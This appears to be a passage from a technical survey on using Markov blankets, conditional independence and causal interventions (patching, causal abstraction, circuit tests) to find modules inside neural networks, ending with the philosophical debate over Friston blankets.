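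In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) considers a weaker requirement, that the false alarm rate for each distribution settles at 5 per cent or less as the data grow. No test that meets this requirement eventually detects every dependence, but Sutherland constructs one that eventually detects any dependence above a threshold chosen in advance. This is a reason to look for approximate blankets, although the result doesn't give a sample size that is sufficient for all distributions.

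### Approximate blankets

A set M is an approximate blanket of a group T, with tolerance ε, if

I(T; rest | M) ≤ ε

where ε is a number of bits. The bound applies to all the remaining variables together, and checking them one at a time isn't enough. The chain rule for information shows how the total builds up:

I(T; R₁, …, Rₙ | M) = I(T; R₁ | M) + I(T; R₂ | M, R₁) + … + I(T; Rₙ | M, R₁, …, Rₙ₋₁)

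Suppose that, given M, T is Gaussian with variance 1, and each outside unit equals T plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 100. Each unit alone shares ½ · log₂(1.01), or about 0.007 bits, with T. But averaging 1,000 of these units removes most of the noise, and together they share ½ · log₂(11), or about 1.7 bits. An analyst who discarded every single-unit dependence below 0.01 bits would wrongly conclude that no information leaks past M. Units can also share nothing with T individually but a lot jointly, as when two units are independent fair bits and T records whether they match.

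The tolerance also has to suit the purpose. Suppose a signal only indicates whether a trigger is present and is active on one input in 10,000. Its entropy is about 0.0015 bits, and its leak can never exceed its entropy. Almost any practical tolerance would therefore allow the leak, however much the signal changes the network's behaviour when it occurs.

Some recent methods use neural networks to estimate blankets without assuming linear relations. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) trains one model to estimate the conditional entropy U of a variable given any set of others. The leak is then the difference between two estimates, U(T | M) and U(T | M, rest). When the leak is small relative to both estimates, modest errors in them can hide it. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) selects a blanket for target variables the user chooses, so someone looking for modules would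 still have to propose the groups.

Another option is to assume that a blanket exists and fit its position. Beck and Ramstead do this for physical systems in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). Their algorithm models a system's state as three parts (outside, blanket and inside) that change over time according to linear rules with Gaussian noise. The rules set some coefficients to zero so that the outside and inside can't affect each other directly. The algorithm then assigns each observed node to one of the parts. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) illustrates it with a cup, whose surface is the blanket. Because the model assumes the independence that a blanket requires, finding a blanket this way is not evidence that the independence holds.

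### Critical neurons, layer by layer

The methods NeuCEPT (2022), relay information (2023) and CircuitLasso (2026) come closest to estimating blankets inside trained networks. NeuCEPT selects neurons in each layer and groups inputs, relay information ranks the neurons of a hidden layer, and CircuitLasso draws a graph of linear dependences. None of them divides a network into modules with verified blankets.

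*NeuCEPT* makes the most direct use of blankets. It starts from the output neuron for one class, such as "goldfish", and uses inputs from that class. In principle, it finds the output's blanket in the last hidden layer, then the blanket of those neurons in the previous layer, and so on back to the input. Each blanket only has to screen off the other neurons in its own layer.

Running this procedure exactly would take too much computation and data, because the target soon becomes a large set of neurons. The method instead searches each layer separately for neurons relevant to the output. The paper justifies this shortcut by proving that, if boundaries are unique, the output's own blanket in each layer is a subset of the set that the full procedure would find there.

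To choose the neurons, the method uses knockoffs, a statistical technique by Candès and colleagues. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a neuron's activations that has the same correlations with the other neurons but adds no information about the output. For each neuron j, the method computes

Wⱼ = importance of neuron j − importance of its knockoff

For an irrelevant neuron, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of neurons with Wⱼ ≤ −t is a reasonable estimate of how many irrelevant ones have Wⱼ ≥ t. If 40 neurons score at least t and three score −t or lower, the estimated share of false selections is (3 + 1)/40, or 10 per cent, with the 1 added as a safety margin. The method picks the lowest t that keeps this share below a chosen limit.

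This guarantee covers precision, the expected share of selected neurons that belong to the blanket. It does not limit how many members the method misses, and a set that lacks one member may not screen anything off. The precision settings were 0.9 to 0.98 for a small digit classifier, but only 0.4 to 0.8 for a classifier of small colour photographs and 0.6 for two bigger models. The guarantee also requires the joint distribution of the activations, which has to be estimated. The paper relies on earlier tests by Candès and colleagues, in which using a rough estimate rarely pushed false selections above the limit but reduced the power to find relevant variables by about 20 per cent.

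Redundancy causes a further difficulty for knockoffs, which test whether a neuron adds information once all the others in its layer are known. In the xor layer, any two of the three hidden units determine the third, so none adds information given the other two. A test that worked correctly would therefore select no neurons, even though the layer determines the output.

After selecting neurons, the method clusters the inputs by their activations on the highest-ranked ones. Each cluster is supposed to represent a different mechanism behind the same prediction. To test this, the researchers trained a network to recognise the ten MNIST digits and then retrained it to classify them only as odd or even. They expected it to keep treating the five even digits as separate cases. A second network was trained on the odd-even task from random initial weights.

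They measured how much uncertainty about the original digit remained once the cluster was known. For the retrained network, this uncertainty was lowest with five clusters, as expected. It was also consistently lower than for the network trained from a random start, whereas clusters based on four standard attribution methods sometimes showed no difference between the two networks. A similar test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, used animals and objects in place of odd and even digits. It gave the same pattern but no clear best number of clusters. These tests support the claim that the selected neurons carry information about subtypes, but they don't measure whether those neurons screen off the rest of their layer.

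The paper's most practical example is CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Of its 1,035 positive predictions, 60.6 per cent were correct, but this fell to 36.7 per cent in one cluster of 150 predictions and rose to 91.3 per cent in another of 180. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Heat maps suggested that the unreliable predictions depended on the edges of the image instead of the lungs, and other researchers had already found that the model used a hospital-specific metal marker. But the example doesn't include a comparison with clusters based on other neurons, so it doesn't show that looking for blankets was necessary.

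### Information relays

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, ask which hidden neurons carry information about a digit from the input to the output. They divide a hidden layer into a candidate set Y_R and the remaining neurons Y₀, and define relay information as

I_R = I(label; output; Y_R | Y₀)

Relay information is the information that the label, the output and the candidate set all share once the remaining neurons, Y₀, are known. If the whole hidden layer screens the label off from the output, relay information reduces to I(label; output | Y₀), the information that the label and output still share when only Y₀ is known. It is then zero exactly when Y₀ alone screens the label off from the output. Hintze and Adami reduce every activation to two values to make the estimate possible, so this holds only approximately in their experiments.

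The search starts with all the neurons in Y_R and repeatedly removes the one whose loss reduces the information least. For 20 hidden neurons, this takes 210 evaluations, whereas checking every possible set takes more than a million. The search took about 30 seconds, compared with about 24 hours for the exhaustive version. Fewer than 0.9 per cent of sets had at least as much information as the set the search chose.

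As a control, Hintze and Adami built a network from ten small ones, each with two hidden neurons and trained to recognise a single digit. The method correctly identified the pair for each digit. They then applied it to an ordinary network with 20 hidden neurons, trained on all ten digits. Information in this network was spread over many neurons, and those that relayed a lot of it were often not essential, because others held the same information. Hintze and Adami conclude that any modules in this network would overlap heavily.

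Hintze and Adami also disabled sets of neurons to see whether relay information predicted the damage. Relay information and set size together explained at least 75 per cent of the variation in damage in the composite network and at least 45 per cent in the ordinary one. Relay information is therefore related to function, but less closely where the neurons are redundant. Redundancy can also make the search's result arbitrary. If three neurons hold the same information as two others, the search may keep either set, depending on which neuron it removes first. Hintze and Adami suggest following every branch of the search, but did not try this because they don't expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks.

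### Regression over features

CircuitLasso works on much larger models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, predict each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components. With the recordings in a matrix X, the method finds the table of weights A that minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in A)

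The second term sets many weights to exactly zero. Each remaining weight becomes an arrow, and the layer order fixes its direction. The method needs only recorded activations, whereas most competing methods change activations and measure the effect on the output.

Yin and colleagues don't calculate blankets, but an analyst could read them from the resulting graph, though safely only if it contained all the important arrows. They tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known because researchers built them in. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a competing method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each arrow's signal, and EAP-ig is a more accurate version. The error counts and recall below are averages over 16 synthetic tasks, and the times also include one realistic task.

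| Method | False arrows per task | Missed arrows per task | Share of true arrows found | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 30% | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 0.54 | 1.65 | 49% | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 40% | 16.3 s |

CircuitLasso is about three times as fast as EAP-ig and nearly as accurate. But the true circuits have only two to eight arrows, 3.3 on average, so a method that reported no arrows would make 3.3 errors per task, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso. Yin and colleagues consider false arrows generally worse than missed ones. For blankets, missed arrows are worse, because they can leave a path open, while a false arrow only makes a blanket larger than necessary. Missed arrows make up 81 per cent of CircuitLasso's errors.

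Yin and colleagues also applied the method to autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 example sentences from a collection about grammar. Some of the arrows make sense, such as those linking features for words ending in "-self" in a chain from layer 8 to layer 12. Another arrow connects a feature for hunger and thirst to the "-self" feature, which they attribute to words that often occur together in the data. With 32,768 features and fewer than 9,000 sentences, many sets of weights can fit equally well, and the penalty determines which set the method selects. An arrow can therefore reflect the choice of sentences or the penalty as well as the network.

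The bias-removal test used a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Yin and colleagues fitted a sparse linear classifier to the autoencoder features of one layer, looked for gender-related features among the most heavily weighted, and set those to zero. On a balanced test set, with features from Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose from 69.6 per cent for a standard classifier to 77.5 per cent. Retraining the classifier without the gender features raised it to 95.1 per cent, the same as training on balanced data. SHIFT, a method that finds such features by intervention, reached 94.2 per cent after retraining. Without retraining, CircuitLasso took 47 seconds and SHIFT took 371, not counting the time people spent interpreting features. The result shows that the features are useful for editing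 a classifier, and Yin and colleagues present it only as a demonstration of usefulness. The test involves only one layer, so it provides little evidence about the arrows between layers.

Because activations are deterministic functions of the prompt, they also state that their regression does not model random causes. They interpret the residuals as "linearization error", the part of each activation that a weighted sum of earlier ones can't reproduce. This error may depend on the earlier activations, so they don't rely on the theorems that would guarantee a correct graph. They acknowledge that the residual stream and the autoencoders' reconstruction error also carry influences that the graph omits.

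The linear model's residuals therefore act like the noise in an ordinary Bayesian network, keeping one activation from making another completely redundant. A regression flexible enough to reproduce the network exactly would have no residuals, and many different sets of earlier activations would then predict a later one perfectly. Yin and colleagues' nonlinear version, which is still far from exact, produced similar graphs and slightly fewer errors on InterpBench, but took 3.7 times as long.

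## Replacing observation with intervention

Recorded activations can show that two units share information, but not that either one sends it to the other. Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two separate sets of units, with no signal passing between them. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts rise and fall together, so the two sets share a lot of information. A method that groups units by shared information would merge them.

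Conditioning on the picture removes this false link, but it would also remove a real one. The picture determines both tracks, so they share no information once the picture is known, even if the shadow track reads the duck count. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to change the duck count without changing the picture and see whether the shadow count also changes.

### Information measured by intervention

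Pearl's notation P(c | do(b)) stands for the probability of c when someone sets B to the value b by hand. It can differ from P(c | b), the probability of c when B happens to have that value. In the burglar alarm network, a ringing alarm makes a burglary more likely, but setting the alarm off by hand does not. Putting the do-operator into the formula for mutual information gives

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) · P(c | do(b)) · log₂ [ P(c | do(b)) / P(c) ]

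Alignment researchers proposed this quantity in 2022 as a component of a measure of modularity. The analyst first records how often B takes each value in normal runs, then reruns the network on the same inputs while setting B to values drawn with those frequencies, regardless of the input.

Two three-node networks show the difference. In both, A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B copies A. In one network C copies B, and in the other C copies A directly.

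| Network | I(B; C) | I(B; C given A) | I(B → C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C reads B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C reads A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In both networks, all three nodes always have equal values, so no measure based on recordings can distinguish the networks. If C reads B, setting B to 1 makes C always equal 1, whereas C normally equals 1 half the time. The logarithm is log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. If C reads A, C still equals 1 half the time whatever the analyst does to B, so the logarithm is zero.

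The formula fails when C combines A and B. Let C be 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. Because B copies A, C is always 0 in normal runs, so P(C = 1) is zero. Setting B at random makes C equal 1 half the time, so the formula gives infinity. An older measure called information flow, which *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) traces to Ay and Polani (2008), avoids this by replacing P(c) with the average of P(c | do(b)) over the values of B. But it gives 0 bits here, because C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the analyst sets B to 0 or to 1.

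Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use a similar example against information flow. Holding A fixed doesn't help, because the measure then draws B from the values it takes for that A, and there is only one. Their alternative is to cut the arrow from B to C and feed C an independent draw from B's normal distribution, while A stays as it was:

strength(B → C) = Σ P(a, b, c) · log₂ [ P(c | a, b) / Σ P(c | a, b′) · P(b′) ]

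The inner sum runs over the values b′ that C might receive in place of b. In this example the formula correctly gives 1 bit, because C's value is certain before the cut and has two equally likely values after it. The formula also gives the right answers for the two networks in the table.

Another way to make mutual information causal is to measure how much an intervention changes a variable's entropy, as *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) discusses. In the last example, setting B at random raises C's entropy from 0 bits to 1, so B's information "gain" about C would be −1 bit. This correctly describes the change in uncertainty, but it isn't an amount of communication.

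### Values, layers and cost

The least certain part of the 2022 proposal was which values to give B. Using their normal frequencies makes rare signals look unimportant. If C copied the rare trigger signal from the earlier example, the measure would give only about 0.0015 bits, compared with 1 bit if the analyst switched the signal on half the time. Janzing and colleagues consider a measure that uses whichever frequencies transmit the most information, but they prefer normal frequencies because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. This is less of a problem in a neural network, where an analyst can set any value as often as needed.

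Modules that span several layers can also affect each other in both directions, since early units in either module may affect later units in the other. Setting every unit in the first module would override whatever it receives from the second, so the analyst has to test each direction separately. To isolate direct influence, the analyst must also block indirect routes. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends holding the receiver's other direct sources fixed, which in a dense network means nearly the whole previous layer.

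An analyst also cannot measure the flow from each unit and add up the results, because information flow does not generally obey a chain rule, as *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out. Each candidate group needs its own test. Twenty units can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, and each split would need new runs over the data. The 2022 proposal suggested using a genetic algorithm to look for the split with the least exchange of information, instead of trying every split, and using a substitute measure that takes less computation for most of the search. At that point, the formula had been checked only on a thought experiment with coin tosses.

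### Defining an interventional blanket

Conditional independence has a direct counterpart for interventions. Let T be a candidate module, M its interface and R everything else. M is an interventional blanket of T if

T under do(M = m, R = r) = T under do(M = m, R = r′)

for every setting m of the interface and every two settings r and r′ of the rest. In other words, hold the interface fixed, change everything outside, and check that the inside does not move. In a noisy system, the two sides would be probability distributions instead of activations. This definition is an extension of the usual one by analogy, not an established tool for dividing up networks.

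Interventional blankets are often smaller, because changing an effect by hand does not change its cause. Burglary has no parents in the alarm network, so its interventional blanket is empty, while its ordinary blanket contains Alarm and Earthquake. Based on the wiring, a group's interventional blanket consists of its members' parents outside the group. For the digit classifier's candidate module, which contains half of each hidden layer, these are the 784 pixels and the other 64 units in the first hidden layer, or 848 units compared with 922 in the ordinary blanket. The remaining 74 units receive signals from the module but send none to it. An analyst can test how the module affects them by swapping the roles of inside and outside.

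The new definition also excludes blankets that exist only because the network is deterministic. The pixels are an ordinary blanket of the candidate module but not an interventional one, because if the analyst holds them fixed and changes the other half of the first hidden layer, the module's second-layer units generally change. The same test rules out a neuron whose exact value happens to identify the image. It also distinguishes the copying network from the comparing network, even though their recordings were identical.

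Dense wiring is still an obstacle, since every nonzero weight lets something outside the module change something inside it. An approximate version would allow the inside to change, perhaps by a small fraction of its normal variation. But later layers can amplify a small change, so the tolerance should also account for the effect on the output.

### Patching and mediation

Activation patching is a standard way to make such changes. The model processes one input, called the base, while the experimenter replaces some activations with the values they had on another input, called the source. Ablation, a related technique, replaces them with zeros, averages or noise. Path patching changes only what chosen units send to other chosen units, and can freeze the remaining units at their base values so that the change can't travel by another route.

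Patching could test an interventional blanket in a few steps:

1. Run the model on a base input and record the activations of the module and its interface.
2. Run it again with the interface frozen at those values and every outside unit patched from other inputs.
3. Compare the module's activations in the two runs, and repeat for many bases and sources.

*Causal Abstraction* (Atticus Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a common theory for these methods. Its account of mediation includes something close to an interventional blanket. Suppose that changing the input from x to x′ changes the output. A set of neurons H completely mediates this effect if running the model on x′, with H frozen at its values for x, gives the same output as x does. H then acts as the interface between the input and the output, at least for this pair of inputs. A full blanket test would also set the neurons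 outside H to other values, whereas here they respond to x′ as usual.

A whole layer of the digit classifier always mediates completely, because every path in the graph passes through it. The experiment is informative only if a smaller set of units also does.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. An alignment assigns a separate group of units to each variable of the algorithm, leaves the remaining units unassigned, and translates the activations of each group into a value of its variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

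Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes a variable for whether each pair matches, then compares the two variables. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four hidden units encode the first variable and four others encode the second.

In one example, only the second pair in the base input fails to match, so the answer is "false", and the first pair in the source input fails to match. Patching the first four hidden units from the source should make the network behave as if neither pair matched, and its answer does change to "true". With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two. The network and the algorithm give the same output on every intervention in the test.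 For a trained network, the share of interventions on which the two outputs agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Unlike a blanket, an abstraction only requires the algorithm's variables to keep the right values, so activations inside a group can change as long as they still translate to the same values. This tolerance is useful because outside signals always disturb a dense network a little. But someone has to propose the algorithm before an abstraction can be tested, while a blanket test needs only a group and an interface. High accuracy on outputs also doesn't show that the assigned groups are isolated from the unassigned units.

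The units don't have to be single neurons. For a network trained on the shapes task, Geiger and colleagues report that an algorithm can learn a rotation of the activations that reveals the two variables, even though they aren't apparent from the weights. But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear translation can align any algorithm with a network. A successful alignment is therefore more convincing when the translation is simple.

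### Testing six circuits

Circuits are the best-known way of isolating parts of language models. Shi and colleagues tested six of them, all in small transformers. Two had a known structure because a compiler had turned short programs directly into network weights. The other four came from earlier studies of trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The indirect object circuit completes "John gave an apple to" with the other person mentioned. The greater-than circuit predicts a later year.

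A proposed circuit can be put through three strict tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit alone and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The minimality test checks whether every arrow in the circuit matters more than arrows from a randomly added path. The independence test knocks out the circuit, scores what remains on each example of the task, and checks whether those scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores.

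| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The independence test reduces each run to one task score and never compares activations inside and outside the circuit, so it does not test for a Markov blanket. A circuit could depend heavily on signals from the rest of the model and still pass if the rest can't do the task alone. A well-isolated circuit could also fail because another part of the model does the same job in parallel. Passing is weak evidence of independence, because it only means that the test found no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses dependence that exists.

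The circuits were still far from random. For example, the greater-than and indirect object circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of the model's arrows. But removing about half the arrows from the greater-than circuit, or a fifth from the indirect object circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

How the researchers knocked out a circuit also affected the results. When they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, knocking out the whole model did less damage on these two tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. This anomaly disappeared when they used zeros instead. The result of a blanket test therefore depends on the values chosen for the outside units.

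### Newer tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested whether a circuit is sufficient or necessary for a task, not whether it has a blanket. *Query Circuits* (2025) removed the circuits that explain a model's answers to individual prompts and measured how well the rest of the model worked. On two collections of multiple-choice questions, the rest of the model scored about 0.1 to 0.2 for faithfulness, similar to randomly built circuits. The removed circuits therefore seem to carry most of what the model needs to answer. Like the independence test, this test doesn't measure whether a circuit is isolated from the rest of the model.

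*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports how much the result of a sufficiency test can depend on the replacement values. At the position where the model gives its answer, the experiment kept 67 attention heads and the late MLP layers and replaced the output of every other head. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the model's margin fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79 or below, so the selected heads preserved none of the behaviour. The test covers only the last stage of the computation, because the heads at all other positions ran normally.

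Even a circuit that passes a sufficiency test may be more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples of two tasks and looked for a single circuit. One task was addition. The other was to remember which object is in which box. They scored a circuit C as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

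where m is the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative, and the empty circuit replaces all components with their values on a different prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, each circuit contained the top 5 per cent of the model's arrows.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
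| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit does not work for the box task, and the box circuit does not work for addition, but the mixed circuit works for both. Of the mixed circuit's arrows, 15 per cent are shared only with the addition circuit, 55 per cent only with the box circuit and 28 per cent with both. A group with a small blanket can similarly be two merged modules, so an analyst would have to check whether the group splits into parts with small interfaces.

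### Activations that no input produces

Interventions can put a network into states that it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may be misleading. Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens. If a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also found that three common kinds of intervention move activations in language models away from their natural distribution.

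They also built a small network in which an intervention gives the expected result for the wrong reason. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the two classes' activations to a B activation changes the answer to A. But for one type of B input, the change comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. An experimenter who looked only at the output would think they had found the normal mechanism.

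A blanket test can't avoid unnatural states. If the interface determines the input, only one state of the outside is compatible with it, so changing the outside while holding the interface fixed creates a combination that never otherwise occurs. This makes the test too strict rather than too lenient. If the inside stays the same under every change, including the unnatural ones, none of the changes reached it. If the inside changes, the analyst has to find out whether the responsible connection ever matters in normal use. Patching the whole outside from a single source input keeps the outside closer to normal than mixing values from many inputs, but it covers fewer combinations.

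A change in activations that doesn't affect what the next layer computes can't mislead anyone about the layers that follow. However, Grant and colleagues warn that a change with no effect in one context can alter behaviour in another. They recommend that experimenters report how far their interventions depart from natural activations and test them in several contexts. They also trained interventions to stay close to natural activations. In a synthetic task, this reduced the measured departure from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Such training lowers the risk that an abnormal pathway is involved but does not rule it out.

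Software can flag suspicious cases, but the cut-off must be chosen carefully. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures an activation's distance from the average in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations, and by default flags distances above 2. But the typical distance for a Gaussian vector of n numbers is about √n. An ordinary activation of 768 numbers would therefore score about 28, and a cut-off of 2 would flag almost everything.

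### Backup components

A component can matter even if removing it changes nothing, because another component may take over its role. Suppose unit B carries a signal s between 0 and 1, unit D computes max(0, s − B), and the output is B + D. D is normally 0, but if B is set to 0, D becomes s and the output stays the same.

| Intervention | B | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s | 0 | s |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | s | s |
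| Set D to 0 | s | 0 | s |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In normal runs D is always 0 and looks useless. Setting B to 0 makes D active, which hides B's role. An analyst who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Freezing D at its normal value before removing B reveals B's effect, and path patching allows this.

Redundancy can hide an effect even if no component changes its behaviour. Suppose three units hold copies of a fair bit and a fourth outputs their majority vote. Replacing any one copy with a random bit never changes the vote, because the other two still agree. By the measure that Janzing and colleagues propose, each arrow from a copy to the vote has a strength of 0 bits, any two arrows together have a strength of about 0.42 bits, and all three have a strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues stress that a set of arrows can have an influence even if each arrow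 alone has none.

The definition of an interventional blanket handles both examples, because it requires the inside to stay fixed when everything outside changes together. But an analyst can test only a sample of the combinations, because even 40 outside units with two possible values each have about a trillion. A random sample would soon detect the majority vote, but it could easily miss a backup that takes over only when many specific components fail together.

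### Results for one set of inputs

A blanket test also covers only the inputs in the experiment. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier findings that published circuits often work poorly on examples chosen to challenge them. Rai and colleagues tested this with 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the wording or the number of people mentioned. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. In only 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did.

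Some circuits transferred poorly to variants of their task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 on recalling the eighth. But the circuits for continuing repeated sequences transferred between all the variants tested, so changing the input does not always change the mechanism.

One response is to divide the inputs before looking for parts. Rai and colleagues describe each example by how much every arrow contributes to the answer, group similar examples, and then find a circuit for each group. This needs no labels for the variants, and the circuits differed in which examples they explained. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need testing. The same approach could give each group of inputs its own interventional blanket, but this would produce several partitions of one network.

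More inputs help, but they can't rule out rare behaviour. If a trigger appears in one input in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Patching between recorded runs can't solve this problem, because a unit that has the same value in every run keeps that value after the patch. Setting a unit to a new value by hand could reveal what it does, but the analyst has to guess which unit and value to try, and the resulting state may be one that no input produces.

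## Whether a blanket marks a real boundary: the dispute over brains and agents

If a group of units passes a blanket test on every input an analyst tries, the result applies only to the variables and inputs tested. Concluding that the group is really a separate part of the network requires a further inference. Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated the same kind of inference since the early 2010s, mostly for cells, brains and organisms.

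### From screening off to a boundary

The best-known use of blankets as boundaries comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His free energy principle describes living systems as if they were acting to keep their sensory inputs predictable. This requires a line between a system and its surroundings, and Friston draws it with a Markov blanket. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A chosen set of variables describes the whole system, and a graph records which of them directly influence which.
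2. In this graph, the inside and the outside influence each other only through an interface.
3. Because they have no direct connection, the inside and the outside are independent given the interface.
4. The interface is therefore the boundary of a real thing, such as a cell or a mind.

Friston illustrated this in 2013 with a simulated "primordial soup", which Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues examine in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Particles move through a thick fluid and exert mechanical and electrochemical forces on their neighbours, although a third of them can't exert the electrochemical kind. They settle into a blob. Friston drew an arrow wherever one particle affected another electrochemically at the end of the run, took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, and used the arrows to identify their blanket. In space, the blanket particles surrounded the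 eight like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the forces only work at short range.

Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, apply the idea to nervous systems. They split the blanket into sensory variables, which carry influence inwards, and active variables, which carry it outwards. The system has a blanket, on their account, if its variables change according to rules of this form:

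- change in inside = f₁(inside, sensory, active)
- change in active = f₂(inside, sensory, active)
- change in sensory = f₃(outside, sensory, active)
- change in outside = f₄(outside, sensory, active)

No rule contains both the inside and the outside. Hipólito and colleagues find this pattern at three scales in standard models of the brain:

| Scale | Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
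| Neuron | conductance of its ion channels | its own voltage and the voltages of neurons that send to it | conductance of the sending neurons |
| Cortical column | stellate cells and interneurons of one column | pyramidal cells that link the two columns | stellate cells and interneurons of the other column |
| Brain-wide network | visual networks | attention networks and default mode network | sensorimotor network |

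In this scheme, a neuron's blanket is a set of voltages, not the cell membrane. No scale is more correct than the others, and at the largest scale the inside and the outside can swap places. Hipólito and colleagues see this as an advantage over theories that divide the brain into modules at only one level. They also argue that boundaries are useful in practice, because researchers who suspect that schizophrenia involves a loss of connection between brain regions can't test this without saying where one region ends and another begins.

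However, Hipólito and colleagues identify these blankets from equations that leave out any direct link between inside and outside. The table therefore describes the structure of the models, and recordings from a brain might not show the same independences. Hipólito and colleagues acknowledge that the equations are unknown in most practical settings, so researchers would have to estimate the interactions.

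### Blankets in the model and blankets in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues accuse writers in this literature of mixing up two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a set of nodes in a modeller's graph, used as Pearl originally intended, to simplify inference. A "Friston blanket" is a boundary that supposedly exists in the system itself. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to the mountains and rivers. They argue that the usefulness of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence that Friston blankets exist.

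Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. If the brain's command is the inside, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is the child's other parent. The hammer therefore belongs to the blanket, and Friston's scheme would classify it as part of the patient's sensory surface. If the spinal neurons are the inside instead, the blanket includes another person who moves the leg by kicking it, because the kick is another cause of the leg's movement.

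The blanket depends on how much detail the modeller includes. If the graph seems too crude because the hammer actually strikes a tendon, adding a node for the tendon would remove the hammer from the blanket. But there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the last synapse. Friston's simulation involved similar choices. Including the mechanical forces, or using a different threshold for what counts as a connection, would have changed the graph and possibly the blanket. Anyone who says that one of these blankets is the real boundary has to justify choosing that graph, and Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that the blanket adds much once the choice has been justified.

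Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, one static and one changing over time. Similarly, the number 1 is the same object among the whole numbers and the real numbers, but has different properties in each. Ramstead also defends an instrumentalist reading, in which all scientific models are useful fictions. On this reading, a blanket is a tool for building models of boundaries, and data can count for or against those models. Bruineberg and colleagues reject the claim that the two blankets are identical. They do not object to instrumentalism, but find it less interesting and doubt that most researchers in the field hold it. In 2019, for example, Ramstead and several co-authors called their own claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological".

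Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction between a blanket as a modelling tool and a blanket as a real boundary, but see a continuum between the two. A researcher can start with a blanket as a tool and then add details about mechanisms, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. As the model's causal claims become more specific, it becomes more reasonable to treat its boundary as real. Bruineberg and colleagues had asked whether the blanket still contributes anything after such additions. Seth and colleagues answer that it specifies the part of the model that deals with boundaries.

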